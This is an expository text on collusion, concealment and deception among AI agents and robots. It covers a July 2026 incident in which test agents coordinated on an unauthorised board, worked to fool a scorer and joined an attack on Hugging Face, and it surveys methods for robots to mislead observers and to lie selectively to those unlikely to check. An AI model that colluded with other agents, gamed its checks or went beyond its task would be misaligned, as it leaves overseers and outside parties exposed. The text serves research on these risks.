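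Collusion between AI systems is cooperation that people don't want. If one robot welds car frames, another inspects them, and both score higher when more frames leave the line, the inspector could learn to pass faulty welds. Hammond and colleagues note that collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, but that it may be hard to say whether simple AI systems intend to collude.

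Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination between language models making driving decisions. They trained one model on American rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A third model described each traffic scene to them. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model had learned a sensible convention, but the two conventions were incompatible. Separately trained fleets of four-legged robots could have the same problem if one learned to yield by moving right and the other by moving left, and testing either fleet alone would not reveal it.

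For conflict, they cite experiments by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared fisheries, pastures and a limited capacity for pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. For collusion, they report that pricing algorithms raised German petrol stations' margins by 28% where two stations competed. These examples involve software, but both problems depend on incentives that could also apply to robots.

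Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but the same abilities may make conflict and collusion worse. Many safety proposals rely on one AI system checking another, and those checks fail if the two cooperate. Checks on the welding line would fail in the same way.

### The July 2026 incident

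In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents, which were programs rather than robots, could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

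The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so these agents shared the aim of getting the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. The main board began when one agent asked others for ideas about its task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board.

The agents then developed much the same remedies for mutual adjustment that roboticists use. They adopted conventions, such as starting every message with the same two letters so that it would appear ahead of other entries. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared resources. They also took on roles. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. While it was active, this second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random,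 nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it.

Some agents acted as recruiters. They looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would give the group information. To do this, a recruiter had to consider what another agent still stood to gain or lose. The agents also understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% were copies of one internal research model.

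When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them joined in. Their reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents wrongly concluded from a published paper on the test that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers they had obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers that would have passed, then spent days trying to deceive the nonexistent check. Sharing information let them divide up the work, but it also spread the false belief, which more than a thousand agents failed to correct.

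Under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, this was collusion, because the agents cooperated in a way their developer did not want. The agents also miscoordinated, duplicating one another's work and sometimes coming into conflict. During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigators can't say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, but an agent working alone could not have done some of the experiments.

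Nobody planned this coordination, but training may have encouraged it. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigation did not cover whether this explains their behaviour. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended in its technical report. It considers communication between agents not inherently problematic but capable of creating risk.

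The account has other gaps. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that these agents may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The model that did the analysis had also taken part in the incident. In *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026), David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, says that the investigators had limited access and a "very tightly bracketed" scope. They did get more data than OpenAI had first provided, including most of the relevant agents' records. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of their attempts at deception were aimed at the scorer.

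### Would robots do the same?

Robots could have the same reasons to coordinate as the software agents. A warehouse might give a fleet a delivery target it can't meet, and robots running copies of one general-purpose model might all look for the same way around it. They would probably understand one another easily, for the same reason the software agents did. They might also be able to leave messages in the maps and job lists that fleets often share. Blocking radio contact between the robots would not be enough to prevent coordination if they could all write notes on the same map.

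But robots couldn't easily reproduce the scale or speed of the incident. OpenAI could launch thousands of agents at once, and each could send a message or try an idea using few resources. A robot has to use its battery to travel, and people may notice if many robots gather at a locked door. A software agent that sacrificed its own run lost its chance of passing a test, but a robot that did something similar could break an expensive machine or injure someone.

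The incident is also weak evidence about robots that infer one another's plans from movement, since the agents coordinated mostly through written messages. Robots can cooperate without written language, for example by developing light signals through trial and error that help teammates. But without it, organising hundreds of them with assignments, recruiters and detailed notes would be harder. The closest comparison is with robots that run on general-purpose models, can write to one another and have been tested only individually.

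## Can competition alone make robots conceal and deceive?

Robots can develop light signals that help their teammates, but under a different scoring rule the same robots may hide what they know and even mislead one another. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) obtained both results at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) and the University of Lausanne, and reported them in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. Their robots could not represent another robot's goals or beliefs, so the experiment shows how much concealment and deception competition can produce without theory of mind.

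Colonies of ten robots searched for food in an arena three metres square. The food and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper beneath them, which was grey under the food and black under the poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also light up a blue ring without losing points, and its camera picked up blue light from every direction. Only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that guided others there could lose its own place.

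The controller was a small network with ten inputs connected directly to three outputs. Eight inputs measured the red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's view, and the other two registered contact with food or poison. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks, and the third switched its blue light on or off. The strengths of the 30 connections made up the robot's whole program. No input identified which other robot was in view, and the robot's memory of touching food faded by half about every 0.7 seconds, so it had no way to keep a record of what another robot had seen.

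The robots' signaling evolved without anyone programming it. The researchers began with random connection strengths and tested 100 simulated colonies in ten one-minute trials each. They bred the next generation from 200 of the 1,000 robots, mixing the parents' programs and adding occasional random changes. After 500 generations, they loaded evolved programs into real robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had.

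The researchers varied how closely related the robots in a colony were and how parents were chosen. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents were either the 200 robots with the highest individual scores or all the members of the 20 best colonies. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and compared it with colonies whose blue lights they had disabled. The table's figures for the size of the changes come from a doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009).

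| Colony members | Parents chosen from | Where robots tended to light up | Effect of the lights on colony performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food, or near poison | Gain |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food, or near poison | Gain |
| Unrelated robots | Best colonies | Near food, or near poison | Gain |
| Unrelated robots | Best individuals | Away from food | Loss of 4.7% |

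The three gains ranged from 7.1% to 16.7%. With clones and colony selection, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight they lit up near poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Both systems were honest, but robots that signalled food scored about 32% more points, probably because a robot can keep signalling while it feeds and its blue light stays visible when other robots block the red. But none of these populations changed systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would no longer have matched the others.

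Honest signals could spread when helping others also helped a robot's own program to reproduce. This was the case among clones, because every robot that followed the signal carried the same program, and under colony selection, because a robot's chances depended on the whole colony's score. When the researchers selected unrelated robots individually, neither reason applied, and a robot that drew others to the food was helping its competitors.

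### How a light became a give-away

In all 20 runs of this last combination, the robots tended to light up away from the food. Yet in 17 of them, robots still approached blue light, which seems a poor response to a light that comes on in the wrong places.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, traced this back to the first generations. They used the same arena and selection rule but added three connections to the network. In one version of the experiment, every robot's light came on at random half the time. As robots got better at finding food and staying there, they crowded onto a disc of paper that covered only 2.4% of the floor, and their lights made it the brightest spot in the arena. The lights revealed where the food was, although no robot was using them as a signal. After nine generations,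 robots had begun to approach blue light.

To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from the most blue light to the least. They then recorded the share of time, *p*₁ to *p*₄, that the food lay in each. The information index is

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4, where *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

The index is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if the light always shows its direction. For example, if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16%, the index would be 0.12.

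In a second version, the use of the light could evolve. The index rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16, when robots still lit up roughly at random. By then a robot that lit up at the food attracted competitors, so robots that stayed dark there scored better and had more descendants. Robots lit up less and less, and the decline was steepest near the food. After generation 52, they were less likely to light up there than near the poison or elsewhere.

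But the information never disappeared. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. Their responses to blue light also varied, with about a third avoiding it and another third approaching it more than twice as strongly as average.

Mitri and colleagues explain this as a balance. Lighting up at the food harms a robot only if others respond. As the light becomes less informative, robots have less reason to approach it, so those that still light up lose less. Selection against them weakens until it removes them no faster than random changes to the programs produce new ones. The pressure to go dark was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, which supports this explanation, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs.

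The researchers also tested the role of random changes by making them a hundred times rarer from generation 250 onwards. Robots then lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%. If random changes alone had kept robots lighting up near food, such a large cut should eventually have had a much greater effect. Selection may have become too weak to remove the existing variety in 250 generations. The light also remained as informative as before, because the robots had become better foragers and more of them gathered at the food.

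### False signals or concealment?

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues suggested that the unrelated robots lit up away from the food as a deceptive strategy, drawing rivals to the wrong place to reduce competition. In the thesis, however, Mitri concludes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other" but concealed information by suppressing their signals. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, a National Geographic article on the later study, described the same behaviour as both deception and concealment.

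A robot that turns off its light at the food is concealing the food. The same robot can also light up elsewhere, which sends a false signal to any robot that has come to treat blue light as a sign of food. The evidence for concealment is stronger. The researchers showed that turning off the light at the food benefited a robot when others followed the light. They did not report whether lighting up elsewhere benefited the sender, as it must to count as deception in the broad sense. Lighting up away from the food may also just be left over from the early random flashing.

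The fall in colony performance is the best reason to suspect that robots were misleading one another. Concealment alone should leave robots no worse off than if none of them had a light, but they scored 4.7% less than robots without lights. Mitri attributes this to the 2.3% of robots that reacted most extremely to blue light and scored close to zero. But a group that small can lower the average by only about 2.3%, roughly half of the loss. False signals could account for some of the rest.

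### Learning to hide

The Lausanne robots scored points only for food, so concealment was a by-product, whereas hide-and-seek rewards concealment directly. In 2019, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). At each moment, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' score was the reverse. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but got no reward for doing so. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

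At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to use a locked ramp to get onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

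Training can lead hiders to lock away the ramps before the seekers can move, as if they had predicted the seekers' plan, even if they make no such prediction. Hiders that happened to lock the ramps were seen less often, and training reinforces whatever leads to a higher score. The agents had memory and could observe opponents in view, but the designers gave them no separate component for modelling opponents. In five follow-up tests, which covered memory, counting objects that had gone out of sight, and building, agents trained on hide-and-seek did better than the alternatives on three. None of the tests measured whether agents could tell what an opponent saw or believed, so the study doesn't show whether they had learned to model one another.

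*Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019) describes agents that learned from a related hiding game that objects still exist when out of sight and that one object can contain another. This is also knowledge about objects, though a hider needs it to predict what a seeker will find.

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) looked more directly for signs of perspective taking. They trained simulated hiders, which saw only their own camera view, against a seeker with a fixed program. They then tested whether a simple classifier could use the activity inside a hider's network to tell whether the seeker could see the hider. The classifier was right 75.2% of the time for the standard hider, compared with 64.4% for an untrained network. It was right 94.6% of the time for a hider trained against a seeker that wandered unpredictably, compared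 with 64.9%. The researchers had not told either hider during training when it was visible.

The networks had therefore picked up information about what another agent could see. That doesn't show that they used it to choose their moves, or that they represented what the seeker believed. A hider that sees the front of a nearby seeker can usually conclude that it is visible. The result also depended on the hider's abilities. When the hider could accelerate to higher speeds and got an extra reward for staying out of sight, the classifier was right only 63.2% of the time, barely better than the 60.0% for an untrained network. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that moderate weaknesses force an agent to learn more about its surroundings, while a fast agent doesn't need to.

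*AgentGarten* (2026) repeats hide-and-seek in simulation with general-purpose models, which act by writing short programs. After each round, they review what went wrong and add advice for the next one to a written playbook. They learn to use objects as tools over several steps, but unlike the 2019 agents, they already knew about tools and shapes from earlier training.

### Contests between physical robots

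Physical robots have also learned competitive tactics that their designers did not specify. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained small drones in simulation and then raced them in a hall. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate before its opponent, 5 for passing it after its opponent, and 50 for finishing a lap first. Small penalties discouraged crashes and abrupt turns. The drones received no reward for speed, overtaking or blocking.

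The drones learned all three. In one physical race, a drone with a slight lead flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame. The drones also adjusted their speed to the state of the race, reaching 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent but only 8.7 after the opponent had crashed. This required very little modelling of the opponent. The network converted the opponent's current position and velocity, the drone's own movements and the location of the gates directly into a flight command, without separately predicting what the opponent would do.

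Races against an unfamiliar drone exposed a weakness in this approach. The unfamiliar drone flew badly and lost to the other types, but it drew all three physical races against the competition-trained drone. The competition-trained drone crashed twice while clearly ahead, and once when both rushed for the same gate at the start. Pasumarti and colleagues blame behaviour that their drone had not met in training, and suggest more varied training and adaptation during the race. Variety also helped in *KlaskTron* (2026), a platform for physical games between learning machines. Training only against the best earlier version of a player was unstable, while training against a mixture of earlier versions produced competent players.

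In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) set two teams of robot cars to build two-storey structures, with enough blocks for only one team to finish. The cars learned to enter the other team's area and raise a block where it would stop the rivals from building, and physical cars did this too. One car also learned to take a block out of the rivals' structure and use it to complete its own team's.

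In *RoboStriker* (2026), a training system for humanoid boxing, fighters learned to slip a punch and strike back. Like blocking and stealing, this can harm an opponent without giving it any false information. A feint would mislead the opponent, because the fighter would begin one punch to draw a guard and then throw another. For this to work, the opponent would have to treat the start of a punch as a sign of what was coming, as the Lausanne robots did with blue light.

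### The conditions for deception

Competition alone is therefore not enough for deception. The drones and robot cars had opposing interests, but they won by moving fast and blocking their opponents. The Lausanne robots also had a signal that others had come to rely on, because it had once been a good guide to food. When robots have both opposing interests and a signal that others rely on, trial and error can produce deception in the broad sense, without intent or a theory of mind. The Lausanne experiment came close to demonstrating this, but no one has yet measured the benefit to the sender.

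A conflict of interest can also be partial. In another experiment, Mitri used groups of eight robots, again selected individually, and varied their relatedness in five steps from unrelated robots to clones. The more closely related the robots were, the more reliably their lights indicated the direction of the food. How often they lit up did not differ significantly between the five levels of relatedness. An inspector who only counted the signals would therefore have missed the change in their reliability, and would have needed to check them against the direction of the food.

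Designers could also use these results to discourage deception. Unrelated robots signalled honestly when the researchers selected whole colonies, so a company could reward its fleet for joint results rather than score each robot separately. This won't help when the robots belong to rival companies, because the fleets would then compete as teams.

### What a model of the opponent adds

Learning to deceive by trial and error is slow. The Lausanne robots took about 50 generations, or 50,000 one-minute trials, to learn to keep their blue lights off near food. A single physical colony running those trials one after another would have needed about five weeks. If someone had replaced the lights with sounds, the robots would have had to learn again from scratch.

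A robot with a model of its opponent can test moves in the model before making them. In the hide-and-seek experiment with two physical robots, Chen, Hu and colleagues trained the hider's model on 1,000 real runs, totaling at most about seven hours. From a single camera view, the hider could then compare 121 possible destinations in 1.4 seconds and choose the one its model rated safest. When pairs of destinations were checked in simulation, the model had ranked the safer one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell only to about 73% when it looked 75% further ahead than in training.

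The model predicted captures with 88.5% accuracy when it received the hider's planned moves as a route drawn on a map, but with 83.0% accuracy when it received them as a list of numbers. So a model of the opponent works better if the robot also represents its own plans well. These scores measure the accuracy of predictions, not how often the hider escaped. A seeker could also exploit the hider's reliance on the model by learning to search the places that looked safest.

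A model that can be updated during a game would help with such opponents. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot keeps revising its estimate of a person's strategy while they play. It also steers the game towards situations where the person's next move will reveal most about their goal. The drones could not do this, because their networks reacted to an opponent's position without estimating what kind of opponent it was.

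A robot that models its rival could also choose when to deceive. If it often sends false signals, others will stop relying on its signals, as the Lausanne robots relied less on blue light once it became a less reliable sign of food. A robot that could predict this might signal honestly for a long time, then send a false signal when it would gain the most. The Lausanne robots could not wait for such a moment because their lights depended only on what they were sensing at the time and on a memory of food or poison that lasted a few seconds at most.

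## How can a robot decide when and how to deceive another?

To deceive selectively, a robot has to work out when a false signal would benefit it and which signal its target would believe. Wagner and Arkin, then both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published a method for making both decisions in 2011. Their robot uses a table of outcomes and a model of its target, so it doesn't need the generations of trial and error that shaped the Lausanne robots.

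The table lists what each robot gains or loses for every pair of actions the two might choose. It is summarised by two figures, interdependence, which is how far a robot's outcome depends on what the other does, and correspondence, which is how far their interests agree. The method flags a situation for deception when interdependence is high and correspondence is low, because a robot has no reason to mislead another whose actions don't affect it or whose interests match its own.

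The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions. In the version that Wagner and Arkin use, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 12. A player's own choice explains 20% of the variation in its points, so interdependence is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.49. The correlation between the two players' points gives a correspondence of −0.8, below the threshold of −0.33.

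In the cooperative game, both players get 12 points if both cooperate, 6 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Interdependence is 0.5, just above the threshold, but correspondence is 1, so the method doesn't flag the game. Wagner and Arkin mistakenly write that the game fails both conditions, but it fails only the one on correspondence.

| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Verdict in the paper | Verdict from the thresholds |
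|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | No |
| Competitive | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Trust | 1.0 | 0.2 | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes or no | No |

The paper gives the same coordinates for the trust game, where cooperation is best unless the other player backs out, and for chicken, where each player gains most by taking a risk while the other plays safe. But it rules out deception in the trust game and calls chicken a borderline case. The points in both games do produce those coordinates, so the thresholds should rule out deception in both. A chicken game with different points could still meet the thresholds.

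Small changes to the thresholds can also change which games call for deception. Raising the first from 0.49 to 0.51 would exclude the clearest case of the five, the competitive game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. Wagner and Arkin leave the values to the designer of each application.

They then generated 1,000 random tables with two actions for each robot, of which 191 met the conditions. A simulated robot that deceived only in those situations earned significantly more than one that never deceived, even when a fifth of its deceptions failed. But the simulation let the robot replace the table from which the mark chose, so it estimates what a successful deception is worth without showing that a robot could carry one out.

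### Choosing a false trail

To carry out a deception, the robot needs a signal that will change what its target does. In Wagner and Arkin's hide-and-seek example, the robot has chosen to hide in the left corridor. The searcher gains 10 points for looking in the right place and loses 10 for looking in a wrong one. The robot works out which search would hurt it most, subtracts 20 points from the value of that search and adds 20 to each of the others. This gives the table of payoffs it wants the searcher to believe.

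The robot then predicts the effect of each false signal it could send. It uses a belief network, which records what causes what and how probable each effect is. Here, the robot's position causes the heat, sound and tracks that a searcher might detect. In the paper's example, all three clues point to the right-hand corridor, and the robot predicts that the searcher will give that corridor a probability of 0.931 and each of the others 0.0345.

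| Corridor searched | True value to the searcher | Value the robot wants it to believe | Expected value after the false clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, where the robot is | +10 | −10 | −9.3 |
| Centre | −10 | +10 | −9.3 |
| Right | −10 | +10 | +8.6 |

The values in the last column are calculated from the probabilities. For the right corridor, the value is 0.931 × 10 − 0.069 × 10, or about 8.6. The robot compares the predicted values for each signal with its target values and sends the signal with the closest match. The match is imperfect here because the searcher would also avoid the centre, but the searcher would no longer go left.

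These probabilities are consistent with each clue being three times as likely to appear in the robot's own corridor as in either of the others. Three such clues give odds of 27 to 1 to 1, so the probability of the false corridor is 27/29, or 0.931. With a single clue it would be only 0.6, so a searcher that can detect tracks but not heat or sound would be much less certain.

### Knowing what the mark can sense

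Wagner and Arkin tested whether knowing a seeker's sensors helps a hider deceive it. They simulated eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision. Before hiding, the hider could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about these sensors, and the seeker always answered honestly. Deception succeeded 78% of the time with no questions and 95% with three.

The paper reports 30 runs for each number of questions, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 78% or 95%. The reported margins of error, 3 to 5 percentage points, are consistent with about 240 runs, which would be 30 for each type of seeker. With only 30 runs, the margin around 78% would be about 15 points.

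The experiment's design largely determines the size of the benefit. Suppose the eight types are equally common, and a seeker always follows a clue it can detect and otherwise guesses. A hider that picks one type of clue blindly will mislead half of the seekers, and the rest will still guess wrong two times in three, so it will succeed 83% of the time. A hider that knows the seeker's sensors can fail only against seekers that have none, so it will succeed 96% of the time. The 95% in the experiment was therefore close to the maximum. A real rival would have little reason to answer the questions honestly, so the hider would have to work out the rival's sensors from its appearance or behaviour.

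The researchers also ran 20 trials with two small wheeled robots, a hider and a seeker. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and a robot usually knocked some over on its way. The hider first drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers fell. To deceive the seeker, it knocked over the markers that usually fell on the way to one place, then hid in another. The seeker, which had made its own practice runs, searched the place the fallen markers indicated.

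The hider could not see the seeker's records, so it relied on its own, much as the simulation account of theory of mind would suggest. The hider had knocked over the red marker on every trip to the centre, but the seeker had done so on only half of its trips. Even so, if only the red marker is down, the centre is the most likely hiding place under both sets of records, with a probability of about 85% based on the hider's and 94% based on the seeker's. The paper gives the 94% as the hider's expectation, but it matches the seeker's records.

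The seeker went to the wrong place in 15 of the 20 trials, or 75%. The other five failed because the hider didn't produce the pattern it intended. In two, it missed the marker it was trying to knock over, and in three, it accidentally hit one that gave its position away.

A seeker that only guessed would have chosen wrongly in about 13 of 20 trials, so the overall score is weak evidence that the deception worked. But the seeker chose wrongly in all 13 trials where the hider successfully produced the false pattern, which would happen by guessing only about once in 200 attempts.

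The deception worked, but on a seeker that took every clue at face value. Wagner and Arkin warn that success in such experiments may reflect a gullible target rather than a good deception. They made each encounter a one-off so that neither robot could learn from the previous one. They also did not compare their method with a simpler one, because beating it might show only that the simpler method was weak. Simulated seekers without sensors missed the hider about 66% of the time, and those with sensors missed it more often because they trusted the clues they detected.

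### Misleading an observer by moving

A robot's movements can reveal its goal. An observer that uses inverse planning infers the goal by expecting the robot to move efficiently, and the robot can exploit this expectation. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) had a robot calculate what such an observer would infer from each possible path, then choose the path that best concealed its goal.

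Suppose a robot has moved from its starting point *S* to *Q*. The probability that the observer gives to a possible goal *G* is proportional to

*P*(*G*) × exp(*V*(*S*, *G*) − *C* − *V*(*Q*, *G*))

where *P*(*G*) is the goal's starting probability, *C* is the effort the robot has already spent, and *V* is the least effort needed to reach the goal from a given point. The effort already spent is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. What remains is how much closer the robot has come to each goal. For example, suppose a bottle and a decoy both start 4 units of effort away, and the robot moves so that the decoy is 3 units away and the bottle 5. The odds in favour of the decoy are then exp(2) to 1, and the observer gives it a probability of about 88%.

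The planner starts with the direct path and gradually bends it to make the real goal seem less likely over the whole movement. The final path swings exaggeratedly towards the decoy, and people tend to choose similar paths. When Dragan and colleagues asked six novices to design deceptive paths for a disc on a screen, 67% of the paths exaggerated a move towards the wrong goal. Another 14% switched back and forth between the goals, 7% went to the wrong goal by the normal route first, and 5% stayed between the two for as long as possible.

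In an online test with 313 people, exaggeration was the most misleading strategy, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The planner's paths misled people about as well as a professional animator's, though one novice's idea, to have the disc hover around the wrong goal, worked better near the end. The method also worked on a seven-joint robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. Some viewers assumed the arm changed direction late only to adjust its angle.

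The robots in these tests tried to deceive people. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina considered an automated observer instead, and asked how close a robot can get to its real goal before the observer rates that goal the most likely. They call the robot's position just before that happens the last deceptive point.

Their observer compares how far the robot still has to go to each goal with how far it had to go at the start. Let *a* be the distance from the start to the real goal, *b* the distance from the start to the decoy, and *c* the distance between the two goals. At a point on the way from one goal to the other, at distance *β* from the real one, the two goals are equally likely when *β* − *a* = (*c* − *β*) − *b*. This gives

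*β* = (*a* + *c* − *b*) / 2

If the real goal is 10 metres from the start, and a decoy is 12 metres from the start and 6 metres from the real goal, the robot can get within 2 metres of the real goal before its path reveals where it is heading. If the decoy were only 8 metres from the start but still 6 metres from the real goal, the robot could get no closer than 4 metres. The best decoys are therefore close to the real goal but farther from the start than the real goal is.

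Masters and Sardina compared five kinds of route on 50 problems that used maps from video games. The table shows how many routes were still deceptive halfway to this limit and just before it.

| Route | Average length | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive just before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the decoy, then to the goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| To the tipping point between the goals, then to the goal | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
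| The same, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, avoiding every position that reveals the goal | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Driving to the decoy first made the trip 74% longer than the shortest route, while avoiding every revealing position was just as deceptive and made it 15% longer. Computing the route that avoided those positions took about 700 times as long as computing the simple route through the tipping point. A robot that often works in the same place could avoid most of this computation by calculating once which positions give its goal away.

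The observer in this study uses only the robot's current position and keeps no record of its route. If the robot drives up to the decoy and continues past it, a person will realise at once that the decoy was not its goal, but this observer will not. Masters and Sardina acknowledge that they assume a naive observer, and consider this reasonable for a first encounter.

The planner also needs a complete map and an accurate model of how the observer reasons. In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler argue that such assumptions prevent earlier methods from handling new problems or realistically large ones. Their robot instead learns to plan deceptive paths by trial and error, using a neural network that works on maps represented as connected points.

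### A robot that lies about a card

Robots can deceive without words, through false trails and misleading paths. In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner applied the same kind of outcome table to spoken statements. A humanoid robot called NAO looked at a playing card, a person who never saw the card guessed whether it was red or black, and the robot announced whether the guess was right.

In the cooperative version of the game, the robot and the person both gained points if the person believed the guess was right. In the competitive version, the robot gained points if the person believed the guess was wrong. Wagner also made the robot either egoistic, choosing the statement that would earn it the most points, or altruistic, choosing the statement that would earn the person the most.

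Each combination of robot and game was run for 20 rounds. The egoistic robot in the competitive game denied every correct guess and told the truth about every wrong one. In the other three combinations, the robot told everyone who guessed wrong that they were right. The altruistic robot in the competitive game therefore lied to its own disadvantage, which isn't deception in Bond and Robinson's sense because the speaker doesn't benefit.

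Wagner stresses that the robot had no concept of a lie. It had a record of the card's colour, a choice of statements, and a table showing how many points each statement would earn. The points depended on whether the person believed the statement, so the robot was still saying something it took to be false in order to be believed. But the designer had built the person's belief into the table, so the robot did not need to work out that people can be misled.

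In a harder version, the person could catch the robot lying by challenging its announcement. The person always guessed correctly, so the robot had to admit it or lie. People in orange uniforms challenged 80% of the time and people in green ones 20%. Under the scoring that fits the reported totals, the robot lost 10 points for telling the truth, gained 10 for an unchallenged lie and lost 30 for a challenged one. Lying therefore had the better expected score when the person was less than 50% likely to challenge.

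| What the robot learned | Lies to likely challengers | Lies to unlikely challengers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it assumed a 50% chance of a challenge | 100% | 100% | −240 |
| How often each person challenged | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| The same, and what each uniform implied | 25% | 92% | −160 |

By this scoring, a robot that never lied would also have scored −240 over the 24 rounds. Lying helped only when the robot could tell who would let it pass. The test was small and the uniforms made the two groups easy to tell apart, but the result is worrying for inspection because a robot that learned to recognise its inspectors could be mostly honest with them while still lying to everyone else.

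### When the mark catches on

Wagner's challengers followed a fixed schedule, so they did not have to detect anything. To test whether marks learn to recognise deception, Dragan and colleagues showed 51 people six movements in a row. After each guess, people saw where the disc really went.

The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first round, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, the ambiguous path fooled significantly more people than the exaggerated one. Once people know that the disc always pretends to head for the wrong goal, they can work out the right one.

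A mixture of honest and deceptive movements worked better over the six rounds than either alone. The researchers treated the situation as a game in which the robot signals truthfully or falsely, and the mark trusts the signal or assumes the opposite. The mark should trust the signal if the robot lies less than half the time and assume the opposite if it lies more. If the robot lies exactly half the time, neither choice gives the mark an advantage. In the experiment, the robot always lied in the first round, when nobody expected it, and lied in four of the six rounds overall. People still mostly believed its signals in the last round.

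The same reasoning applies to three corridors, with a different result. If the hider always leaves its trail in a wrong corridor, an alert searcher can rule that corridor out and will find the hider half the time. If the hider leaves the trail in its own corridor one time in three, the trail gives no information about where it is, and the searcher finds it a third of the time, as it would with no trail. Deception therefore gains the hider nothing over concealment once the searcher has fully adjusted, and helps only while the searcher still puts some trust in the trail.

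A mark can also look for clues that are harder to fake. It can record the whole route, which would expose a robot that drives up to a decoy and then leaves. It can compare several kinds of evidence, since a hider that plants false tracks may fail to hide the heat of its motors. Or it can run a test, as in the 2026 system that steers a game towards situations where a person's next move reveals their goal. For example, a robot guarding two doors could block the one its rival seems to be approaching. The rival would probably look for a way around if that door were its real goal, but would have less reason to if it were bluffing.

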